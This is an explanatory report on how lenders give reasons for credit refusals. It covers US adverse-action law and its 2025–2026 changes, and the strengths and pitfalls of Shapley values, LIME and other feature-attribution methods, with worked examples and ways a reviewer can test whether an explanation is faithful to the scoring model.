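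Some refusals can be explained without a comparison. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If Mara, the applicant from the first example, had failed an American lender's minimum-income rule, the notice would have to give her income as the reason, whatever her score. If a lender uses both a score and a person's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review.

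A refused applicant may also receive a second list, which explains their credit score. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. According to the commentary, these factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal, and the two lists can differ, for instance because the lender also looked at income.

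### Federal guidance after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Choosing reasons is harder for complicated models. In January 2025, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* reported on examinations of lenders that used such models. According to Compliance Cohort's summary, *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights*, auto lenders often failed to ensure they chose the right reasons and had not validated their methods. Examiners told them to test those methods.

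The CFPB has since withdrawn much of the federal guidance on this problem. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not match the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

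In April 2026, bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing models that banks had used since 2011, and rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Five days later, the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) says the amendments cover neutral policies that have unequal effects on protected groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes. None of these concerns the reasons in a refusal notice.

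The duty to give principal reasons still stands, as does the commentary on how to choose them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the commentary has no exception for complex models. A lender must disclose a factor that was a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A refused applicant has the same right to reasons as before, but can no longer cite a current circular that explicitly applies it to algorithms. Older explanations of the law may therefore be out of date. *SHAP in Practice*, for example, treats both the 2022 circular and SR 11-7 as current.

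### The argument over short lists

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that neither of the CFPB's two methods measures how far an applicant was from the cut-off on any factor. Both identify the factors on which she is furthest behind other people, and she may be unable to change those.

Barocas and colleagues see some value in telling an applicant what counted most against her. She may deserve to know this even if she can do nothing about it, and a list of the easiest changes could hide the fact that the decision depended largely on something outside her control. Such a list would help her more with her next application, though. The researchers complain that people rarely discuss, or even recognise, the choice between these two aims.

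They also object to the power that a partial list gives the lender. A lender that does not want to admit that it penalises people who have moved could choose the comparison that puts Rosa's account age first, and nothing in her notice would reveal this. As of 2019, Barocas and colleagues could not tell whether firms used the methods in the commentary.

A short list can also lead people to undo something that was helping them. In one of the paper's examples, a lender advises someone to increase her income, so she takes a better-paid job and loses points for length of employment, which the lender never mentioned. Rosa's notice would not need to include her clean payment record, although that record gave her 200 of her 310 points. If she fell behind on a bill while trying to reduce her enquiries, she could easily end up with a lower score.

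A reason can also mislead if it doesn't say whether a value was too high or too low. Given "length of employment" as a reason, most people would assume that theirs was too short. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, so waiting could make a person's score worse.

One of their criticisms is that lenders with different data might scale income and years of employment differently. This is a weaker objection here because Rosa's lender, like SCHUFA, measures every factor in points and only has to choose the reference point.

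There is also a good case for short lists. Congress required lenders to give reasons in 1976 partly to educate consumers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which contrasts a bare statement that someone doesn't meet a lender's standards with useful facts, such as a short residence or a recent change of job. An applicant would probably learn less from a list of 56 contributions, most of them tiny, than from the four largest. The CFPB's commentary sets no limit on the number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders have their own motive for keeping lists short, because full explanations could let outsiders reconstruct the model or game it.

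These arguments support a short letter but do little to justify keeping the method secret. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose, at a minimum, how they generate their explanations. Rosa's letter would need only one more sentence, saying that the lender compared her with applicants who narrowly passed. A reviewer handling her complaint is less likely than she is to be overwhelmed by detail, and should ask for every contribution and every reference value.

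### Models built to supply their own reasons

Reasons also may not explain a score correctly when they come from a different model. Some developers have proposed scoring people with a complex model and explaining the results with a simpler one, called a proxy. McBurnett and colleagues tested this with a neural network and a logistic regression proxy that used the same 30 factors. For 95% of consumers, the two models' lists of reasons differed. In the network, one person lost more points for debts sent to collection than for any other factor, but the proxy's first reason was her credit card use, which wasn't among the network's top four.

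Equifax sells this kind of network, so it has an interest in the result. The 95% also includes lists that differ only in order, which would mislead fewer people. But a reason that had little effect on the score is no use to the applicant, and a lender that relies on a proxy has to show that the proxy isn't producing such reasons.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, avoided the problem by building a model from which the reasons for a score could be read directly. They used data on about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on a home, with 23 factors each, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. The task was to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

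The two-layer additive model groups the factors into subscales, calculates a result for each subscale, and then combines those results into a prediction. Traditional credit scores have a similar structure. FICO's score, for example, has five groups of factors, and payment history has the largest weight, at 35%.

Within a subscale, the model builds up each factor's points in steps. One factor is an outside estimate of the person's creditworthiness, and the model has thresholds for it at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An applicant receives risk points for every threshold that she is below. Someone with an estimate of 33 is below all four and gets

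0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799

where everyone with a recorded estimate gets the −1.094. Someone with an estimate of 81 or more gets only that last number. Compared with the best possible value, the low estimate therefore contributes 2.893 to the risk total of its subscale. The developers do not allow negative points for falling below a threshold, so a better estimate can never increase the predicted risk. This makes a reason such as "estimate too low" safe to act on, at least as far as the model is concerned.

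Chen and colleagues explain a refusal by finding the subscales that mattered most, then the most important factors within each. The reasons come from the same numbers as the prediction. The online tool shows the whole calculation, so a reviewer can follow it from the factors to the result.

They also offer summary-explanations, which are rules consistent with every past case in the data. For one refused applicant, the rule might be that the model had predicted default for all 594 other applicants whose credit accounts were, on average, less than 48 months old. Such a rule is easy to misread because it describes the model's predictions, and some of those 594 people may have paid. It also does not show that young accounts contributed most to this applicant's result, because many of the 594 may have had other problems too.

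Chen and colleagues contrast their approach with the messages that credit agencies send to consumers. In their example, an agency praises one person for using little of her available credit and warns her that she has fewer than five open accounts. An additive model with one term for credit use and another for the number of accounts could produce both messages, and both would be accurate. Chen and colleagues, however, consider the messages contradictory and blame explanations added afterwards to a secret model. The consumer's problem is that she doesn't know how many points each factor is worth, which she could learn from a published model.

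FICO's award to the system reflects the judgement of credit experts, not refused applicants. The model passes each subscale's total through a curve before the second layer adds the results, so a factor's effect on the score can depend on the other factors in its subscale. The contribution formula works for whole subscales, but dividing a subscale's effect among its factors takes an additional rule, such as Shapley values. These average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added.

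## Reading feature attributions when factors interact

In an additive model, a factor's contribution depends only on the person's value for that factor and the reference point. When factors interact, it also depends on which other factors the reviewer has already taken into account. Someone has to choose a rule for handling this dependence, and different rules can produce different lists of contributions for the same person, all calculated correctly.

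Suppose a lender's model puts the risk of default at 50% for applicants who have both many recent enquiries and a short credit history, and at 10% for everyone else.

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Few enquiries | 10% | 10% |
| Many enquiries | 10% | 50% |

Lena has many enquiries and a short history. Her risk is 50%, compared with 10% for an applicant with neither, and a reviewer wants to know how many of the 40 extra percentage points come from the enquiries. The reviewer could start with the other applicant's record and change it into Lena's, one factor at a time. If the enquiries change first, the risk stays at 10% until the history changes too, so the history gets all 40 points. If the history changes first, the enquiries get all 40. Neither factor has any effect without the other, so there is no basis in the model for preferring either order.

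### Averaging over the orders

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to avoid this choice, for games in which a team divides its winnings. Lena's enquiries add 0 points in one order and 40 in the other. The average over the two orders is 20, which is their Shapley value. Her history also gets 20.

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

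where φᵢ is the contribution of factor i and n is the number of factors. The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The model's output when only the factors in S have the person's values is v(S), so the last bracket is what factor i adds once the factors in S are in place. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those factors come before i.

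In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for American insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) works through the Shapley formula with three people in a kayak. In an hour, Alice alone covers 5 km, Bob 4 km and Carol 6 km. Alice and Bob together cover 7 km, Alice and Carol 8 km, Bob and Carol 7 km, and all three 9 km. The formula calculates Alice's share from four cases.

| Already in the kayak | Share of orders | What Alice adds | Share × addition |
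|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5 − 0 = 5 km | 1⅔ |
| Bob | 1/6 | 7 − 4 = 3 km | ½ |
| Carol | 1/6 | 8 − 6 = 2 km | ⅓ |
| Bob and Carol | 1/3 | 9 − 7 = 2 km | ⅔ |
| Total | 1 | | 3⅙ km |

The same calculation gives Bob 2⅙ km and Carol 3⅔ km, and the three shares add up to 9 km.

Sheh describes four properties of Shapley values. The contributions add up to the total. Two factors that do the same job get the same contribution, and a factor that never changes anything gets zero. If a task has several parts, a factor's contributions to the parts add up to its contribution to the whole. No other formula has all four properties, which is the main argument for using Shapley values.

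Lena's list shows 20 and 20 because of the rule that equivalent factors get equal contributions. The equal split comes from this rule, which is sensible for sharing money, but nothing in the lender's model corresponds to half of a jump from 10% to 50%. The same rule splits the ten of Mara's 45 points that depended on her having both enquiries and a missed payment. Each of those two factors gets five, so her list shows 15 for enquiries, 20 for the missed payment and 10 for the new account.

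Lena's list changes with the reference point, as it would in an additive model, but here the change is harder to undo.

| Lena compared with | Difference in risk | Enquiries | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enquiries, long history | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Many enquiries, long history | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Few enquiries, short history | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The average, if all four groups are equally common | 30 | 15 | 15 |

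A reviewer can no longer convert one list into another by applying the same shift to everyone, because the correct shift for Lena differs from the correct shift for an applicant with a long history.

Removing either factor alone would lower Lena's risk by all 40 points. This is the most useful fact about her case, but none of the four lists shows it, because the entries in each list must add up to 40 and each factor would need an entry of 40. A reader of the list with 20 and 20 would probably expect her risk to fall to 30% if she had fewer enquiries, but it would fall to 10%. A reader of the list with 0 and 40 would think the enquiries did no harm.

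Most lenders that use Shapley values calculate them with software such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of factors. Twelve factors, as in SCHUFA's score, form 4,096 sets, and the 56 factors in one of Equifax's test models form about 72 quadrillion. For many models the software therefore uses a sample of the sets, so the contributions it reports are estimates.

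### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME, another common method, explains a score with the weights of a linear model instead of dividing up a difference. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) describes LIME as making altered copies of a person's record and fitting the linear model to the results in that person's neighbourhood. Copies close to the original usually count for more.

LIME's results depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If all four combinations of enquiries and history count equally, Lena gets 20 for each factor. If the copy that differs from her in both factors counts for almost nothing, she gets 40 for each. That is how much her risk would fall if she removed one factor, but the fitted model also predicts a risk of −30% for an applicant with neither.

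A LIME explanation can miss a factor completely if its neighbourhood is very small. Suppose the lender counts five enquiries or more as "many" and Lena has nine. Copies with eight or ten enquiries all have a risk of 50%, so an explanation based only on these copies would give enquiries a weight of zero.

### What to put in place of a missing factor

To calculate v(S), someone has to decide which values the model receives for the factors outside S. If the reference point is a single applicant, the software uses that applicant's values. If it is an average over many people, there are two common choices:

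- Independent variation combines the person's known values with other people's values for the missing factors, whether or not they fit together. Researchers call this "interventional" SHAP.
- Filling in from the observed pattern only uses values that occur among people who share the known values. Researchers call this "observational" or "conditional" SHAP.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how far apart the results can be. Its example model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which always equal each other and are 0 or 1 equally often. The output is x₁, so the model never uses x₂. For a person with 1 for both inputs, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

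| Known factors | Output, observed pattern | Output, independent variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ and x₂ vary together as observed, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁. Whichever is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. This gives x₂ half the credit, although the score doesn't use it. If the two factors are varied independently, x₂ contributes nothing in either order and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

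Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to give x₂ credit. They argue that an explanation of a model should describe how changing an input affects the output, and changing x₂ has no effect. Sundararajan and Najmi, and Datta and colleagues before them, also favour varying the factors independently. Lundberg and Lee's original theory uses the observed pattern, as do Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues. The SHAP software nevertheless varied the factors independently, because the observed pattern is difficult to estimate. Janzing and colleagues think this shortcut was the right method, and that researchers who tried to bring the software closer to the theory were making it worse.

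They also ran experiments with linear models, in which independent variation came much closer to the correct contributions. But they defined the correct contribution as the weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average, which is what independent variation is meant to produce for a linear model. Someone who prefers the observed pattern would dispute that standard, so the experiments do little to settle the argument.

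Varying factors independently creates a serious problem: the model has to score people who could not exist. Sheh gives the example of a model that uses age and height. To find the contribution of age for a one-year-old, SHAP combines that age with every height in the data, including six feet. Since most people in the data are adults, a six-foot baby counts for more than a two-foot one. The model's training data included no such baby, so its output is likely to be close to random. A credit model would have the same problem with a 19-year-old who has held an account for 20 years.

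Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, defend both choices in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An earlier critique had treated the existence of two versions as a fundamental problem for Shapley values, and they reply that the versions suit different purposes. A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model" and vary factors independently. A biologist using a model to find out which genes affect a disease cares little about that particular model, and is better off with an explanation that follows the observed pattern.

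The paper tests both cases. For loans, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's factors by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them with average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking was based on independent variation than when it was based on the observed pattern. This is expected for a linear model, because the ranking from independent variation begins with the factors whose change moves the output most. For genes, the researchers simulated an outcome that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and they identified more of the 40 by using the observed pattern.

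Credit for an unused factor can also be useful to an auditor. In another test, Chen, Janizek and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts death within five years. It still received credit under the observed pattern because it is correlated with factors in the model, such as waist circumference. Likewise, if a lender leaves out nationality but uses factors that track it closely, nationality would receive credit under the observed pattern but none under independent variation. The paper notes that an auditor can also look for such substitutes more directly by checking correlations.

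*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also treats independent variation as the natural choice for a loan applicant, and presents a decomposition that combines both versions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for which factors influence which in the real world. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the unused x₂ would get half the credit if it caused x₁, and none if x₁ caused x₂. Someone has to supply those causal relationships, and people often disagree about them for a credit file.

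Only one formula has Shapley's four properties, but there are several Shapley values for the same prediction, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Without a note on how the lender treated missing factors, a reviewer who receives a list of contributions can't tell whether the model uses a factor, even when its contribution is zero or large.

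Correlation causes another problem when the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked by the proof software Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the scorecards with the ages of a customer's oldest contract and oldest card fitted the records about equally well, but one used only the contract and another only the card. A faithful ranking puts the contract first for one scorecard and the card first for the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two factors tied would avoid the contradiction, but the ranking would then be incomplete because it wouldn't order every pair. After retraining, an applicant's main reason can therefore change from one of these factors to the other even if her finances haven't changed.

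### A deciding factor with a contribution of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva argue against SHAP in *Explainability is Not a Game* with the example of a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The college predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for humanities and science students.

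The student has honours status, comes from an urban home and studies sciences. The model predicts 1 for every honours student and for nobody else, so her honours status fully determines her prediction of 1. But her SHAP values are 0 for honours status, about +0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for studying sciences.

Honours status has a contribution of zero because its increases and decreases cancel out when weighted over all orders. If it comes first, it lowers the expected number from the average prediction of about 1.42 to 1. If her field of study comes first, the expected number falls to 0.5, and honours status then raises it to 1. If the predictions for arts students without honours were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would have the largest contribution, at about 0.28, even though the predictions for honours students would be the same.

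Huang and Marques-Silva chose the numbers to produce this result and assumed all combinations of the factors are equally common. They also searched all yes-or-no models with four yes-or-no factors. None had a complete reversal, in which every relevant factor gets zero and every irrelevant one gets credit, though many had other problems. So the example proves that a deciding factor can get zero, but it doesn't show how often this happens in credit models.

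In SHAP's defence, the list correctly explains why the prediction is 1 and not the average of 1.42, and being an honours student does push the number up compared with scientists and down compared with arts students. But this helps only readers who know that the list explains the difference from the average. Most people who see a zero next to a factor will conclude that it didn't matter.

Huang and Marques-Silva prefer logical explanations. One kind gives the smallest set of factors that guarantees the result, whatever values the others take. Another gives the smallest set that has to change for a different result to be possible. For the student, both sets contain only honours status. For Lena, many enquiries and a short history together guarantee the result, and changing either one is enough to get a different result. None of her four attribution lists contained this fact. However, finding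 such sets can take a great deal of computation, and they don't show how large each factor's effect is.

### Inferring what a change would do

For flexible models, a factor's positive contribution can be no better than a guess at whether lowering the factor would lower the score, though people often read it as a sign that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

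Omar applies to the same lender as Lena. He has many enquiries and a long history, so his risk is 10%. If the four groups are equally common, the average risk is 20%, and Omar's Shapley values are +5 for enquiries and −15 for history. But his risk would also be 10% if he had few enquiries. The +5 comes from applicants with short histories, whose risk does depend on enquiries.

The theorem generalises this to methods that are "complete", meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the average output, and "linear", meaning that in an additive model each factor's contribution depends only on its own term. SHAP is both. For any contribution, such as +5, and any way the output might respond to small changes in the factor, a rich enough class of models includes one that has both. Someone who sees only the +5 therefore can't tell whether a small increase in the factor would raise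 the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the model is highly flexible, as most neural networks are, and that the reference group includes people with noticeably different values. They also assume that the user relies on the contribution alone and wants an inference that holds for every possible model. The problem disappears for linear models, but even for a family of simple curves, the researchers show that the sign of the contribution points the wrong way at least a quarter of the time.

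The models lenders train may behave better than the worst cases in a proof. To test this, the researchers trained small neural networks on five standard sets of tabular data, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases from each set, they changed one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output responded. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and other methods that look only at inputs close to the person's own sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases, and a method's output doesn't show whether it has worked.

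The paper's remedy is to change the factor and run the model again. By the paper's formula, five altered copies of the input are enough to detect with 92% probability that a change of up to 5% in one factor moves the output by 1%, provided the output can't change faster than the factor does. The number of copies grows quickly when factors have to vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten factors. A lender with access to its model can still run that many, but an applicant usually can't run the model at all.

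### How much a list reveals about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses an even lower standard, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of results that the model might otherwise give to other people. An explanation that fails this test adds nothing to what the reader already knew from the person's own result.

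One of their main findings concerns decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on the way to any result. If a reader knows that a lender uses a tree but knows of no limit on its depth, one person's exact SHAP values don't rule out any results for other people. For practically any finite group of other people, and any set of results that was possible given what the reader already knew, some tree gives them those results and gives the first person the same SHAP values, because a deep tree can treat each person as a special case.

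Lists for more people don't help, because the result also holds for SHAP values from any finite number of people. It even holds for additive models with one tree per factor, if those trees can be arbitrarily deep. SCHUFA's score doesn't have this problem, because the published table contains the whole model, so readers don't need to infer it from anyone's contributions.

SHAP becomes informative when the reader knows a limit on the depth. But the proof assumes that any combination of values is possible, and perfectly correlated factors can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. If x₁ always equals x₂, varying them independently gives contributions that depend on nonexistent people whose two values differ. The reader may then learn nothing from the contributions about the model's results for real people.

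The proof covers only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability. A deep tree that exactly matches another tree's SHAP values may be possible, but it may not be one any lender would train. They deny that explanations are "wrong or useless", and consider them good for exploring data and finding errors in code. They object to using explanations for high-stakes decisions in which people expect them to be reliable. They also warn that being informative is only a minimum requirement, so a list that passes their test may still not help in practice.

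These results are a good reason not to use a list of contributions as the only evidence of how a model would treat another applicant, or the same applicant with different details, but they are a much weaker objection to using lists to decide what to investigate. For example, a developer who sees a large contribution from a customer number has probably found a bug, and can confirm it by removing the number and running the model again.

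### When two methods disagree

People who use several methods often get conflicting lists. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. According to a survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

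Newer measurements suggest that feature attributions are less accurate when factors interact. On artificial data, where the true importance of each factor is known, Katakam found that LIME's rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with the truth when the data followed a linear rule, but only 0.23 when factors interacted. SHAP's correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.47. On real data about income and credit card default, the methods picked out about equally important factors when Katakam averaged their results over many people. An auditor who wants to know which factors matter overall may therefore get similar answers from different methods, even when an applicant asking about their own score would get different ones.

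LIME with a small neighbourhood gives Lena 40 and 40, and SHAP gives her 20 and 20 or 15 and 15, depending on the reference point. All of these results are correct, and they differ because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which list is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They want anyone who reports a list to report the assumptions behind it.

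Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as one signal alongside other checks. If this training makes a model simpler, the model may well be easier to explain. But once a developer has trained a model to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

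Like the choice of reference point, the choice of method lets a lender pick the list it likes best. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which method and reference point the lender normally uses, and whether it chose them before Lena complained.

### What a reviewer can say about Lena

Suppose the reviewer has the list with 20 points for enquiries and 20 for history, and knows that it compares Lena with someone who has few enquiries and a long history. The table shows which statements the list supports.

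| Statement | Does the list support it? |
|---|---|
| The model puts Lena's risk 40 points above the comparison applicant's. | Yes, because the contributions add up to the difference. |
| Enquiries and history each account for 20 points, averaged over both orders. | Yes. |
| With few enquiries, her risk would be 30%. | No. It would be 10%. |
| Many enquiries add 20 points to anyone's risk. | No. They add nothing for Omar. |
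| Her enquiries make her more likely to default. | No. The list describes the model, and the model may be wrong about her. |
| The lender refused her because of her enquiries. | No. That also depends on the cut-off and the lender's other rules. |

Plotting many people's SHAP values can make the mistake about other applicants more tempting. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and 53-year-olds have values around zero. In a plot, the values rise with age, so the doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older.

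The researchers show a case in which the plot rises, but the patient's predicted risk falls when they increase his age and keep everything else the same. This can happen because the SHAP values of other factors also depend on age. For example, a model might treat chest pain during exercise as more or less serious at different ages, and that change appears in the SHAP value for chest pain, not the one for age. In an additive model, each factor's SHAP value depends on that factor alone, so the plot shows exactly how the prediction would change.

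Few complex models are additive everywhere, so the 2026 paper proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also test it near the person's own values. For the 43-year-old, the provider would take the 50 most similar patients, change their ages one at a time and show the range of resulting changes next to the SHAP values. If the range is narrow, the doctor can use the plot to estimate the effect of age for similar patients. If it is wide, the provider must tell the doctor not to use the plot that way.

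It would be simpler for Lena's reviewer to ask the lender to run her record through the model twice more, once with few enquiries and once with a long history. Both results would be 10%, so the reviewer would know that either change alone would have removed the whole increase in Lena's risk.

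## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible. The most direct test is to change one factor in Lena's record and rescore it, because the result comes from the model itself. If an explanation named enquiries as the main reason for her high risk, but her risk stayed at 50% with few enquiries, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the explanation. The reviewer should also change a factor that the explanation ranks near the bottom. If that moves the score further than changing the top-ranked factor, the ranking is a poor guide to her case.

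The test can also reject a good explanation. Suppose another lender's model puts the risk at 50% for anyone with many enquiries or a short history, and at 10% for people with neither. Pia, an applicant, has both, so changing either one alone would leave her risk at 50%. A reviewer who changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although changing both would lower her risk to 10%. Pia's Shapley values, compared with someone who has neither problem, are 20 points for each factor, which is closer to the truth. Testing pairs of factors would reveal their combined effect on Pia's risk, but a model with 12 factors has 66 pairs and one with 56 has 1,540.

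The result also depends on the new value. Changing Lena's nine enquiries to eight would leave her risk at 50%, because both count as "many". Showing that a factor doesn't matter therefore requires testing several realistic values.

### Repeating the explanation

SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same record can produce different lists. The samples can be very small. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, calculated SHAP values for language models that estimated financial risks. They sampled only four of the roughly 51 quintillion orders in which 21 factors can be added, and each loan still took about 440 runs of the model.

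A reviewer can rerun the explanation with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which samples the software draws. If enquiries rank first in 11 of 20 runs and history in the other 9, the lender needs more samples before it names either as the main reason.

Repeating the explanation with several reference points shows how much it depends on which one is used. Drawing more samples will not remove these differences. A factor that ranks first every time is safer to report as the main reason than one that ranks first in a single comparison.

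Explaining the results of similar people is another useful check. In one heart disease example from Günther and colleagues, the SHAP value for age was positive for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, including people of almost the same age. The patient's own value may be correct, but a doctor can't assume it holds for similar patients.

A list of factors can also be wrong in the same way every time, for example if the lender's software mixes up two columns on every run. Two methods can also give stable lists that contradict each other. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall but largely disagreed on their order. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Repeating either method would not show which ranking to use.

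### Trying the method on a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on artificial data, where they know which factors matter. Katakam did this in the 2026 benchmark that found SHAP and LIME got worse when factors interacted. The benchmark has three data sets, each with 5,000 cases and 20 factors, but only five or six of the factors affect the outcome. Their effects simply add up in the first set, mostly follow curves in the second, and depend on pairs of factors in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each set and applied five explanation methods to new cases that the network had classified correctly. He repeated everything with four random seeds.

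Integrated gradients, input × gradient and Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, all use the slope of the model's output, meaning how fast the output changes with each factor. AGOP-IxG also filters out directions in which the output hardly varied during training. The table shows the share of total attribution each method gave to factors that did not matter, so lower is better.

| Method | Effects add up | Curved effects | Interactions |
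|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Input × gradient | 30% | 46% | 54% |

Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, tested his own method, which came first on most of the artificial measures. LIME was slightly better at identifying the five relevant factors when their effects were added together (91.5% correct against 89.5%).

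For the two real data sets, on income and credit card default, no one knows which factors truly matter. Katakam therefore replaced the factors each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. The five methods almost tied. On income, integrated gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last. On credit card default, LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third. No method was best throughout, so a lender can't defend its choice of method by saying it is the best overall.

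Both tests have weaknesses. In the artificial one, the "true" answer comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the network. The networks for the two harder sets classified every training case correctly but only about 85% of new ones, because the data contained random errors. They had probably memorised some of those errors, perhaps using irrelevant factors, and a method that correctly reported this would score lower. Katakam also calculated the true answer from slopes, which may favour methods that also use slopes.

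The retraining test examines a new model instead of the one that made the decision. On the income data, accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% after Katakam removed the factors that some methods ranked highest, probably because the new network used correlated factors in their place.

A simpler test is to run the lender's explanation software on a scorecard. Anyone can check Rosa's contributions by subtraction, so if the software gets them wrong, it is no use for a harder model. If it gets them right, the reviewer should also try it on Lena's table, because the scorecard only tests whether the software works when factors don't interact.

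A model's owner can also produce a harmless-looking explanation that hides something the model relies on. A reviewer therefore needs access to the scoring model as well as its explanations. For rescoring, the reviewer only needs to submit altered records to the version that made the decision and get the scores back, which doesn't require access to the code.

### Measuring the weights a language model used

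A language model can also score a case by taking the applicant's details as text and producing a number or a decision. If asked how it weighed those details, it also produces weights or reasons. These are further text and may not match how the model arrived at the score, whereas SCHUFA's points are the numbers that make up the score.

To measure the weights it used, a reviewer writes many files in which the factors vary independently, has the model score them all, and fits a regression:

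score = b₀ + b₁ × missed payments + b₂ × postcode + … + error

Here postcode is 0 for one area and 1 for another, and b₂ is its measured weight. Because the reviewer chooses the values, factors such as postcode and income don't vary together as they do in real files.

Such a regression can describe a language model's behaviour well. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) fitted one to the scores Google's Gemini 2.0 gave job candidates, and it accounted for 90% of the variation. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated the weights of models that judge other models' answers, and the estimates from two halves of the data agreed closely. Both papers treat the weights as a summary of the model's behaviour, and this summary need not match the model's internal computation. Like the linear models that LIME fits, it can miss interactions such as the one in Lena's case.

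A reviewer can sometimes check a single factor more simply. Suppose a lender's language model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and each score comes with an explanation that postcode had no weight. The reviewer makes 100 pairs of files that differ only in postcode, and in 30 pairs the two files get different scores.

This does not yet contradict the statement, because language models often give different answers to identical input. So the reviewer also runs 100 files twice without changing anything. If the score changes in 28 of them, postcode explains almost none of the 30 differences. If it changes in 12, postcode explains about 18 of the differences, because the reviewer changed nothing else.

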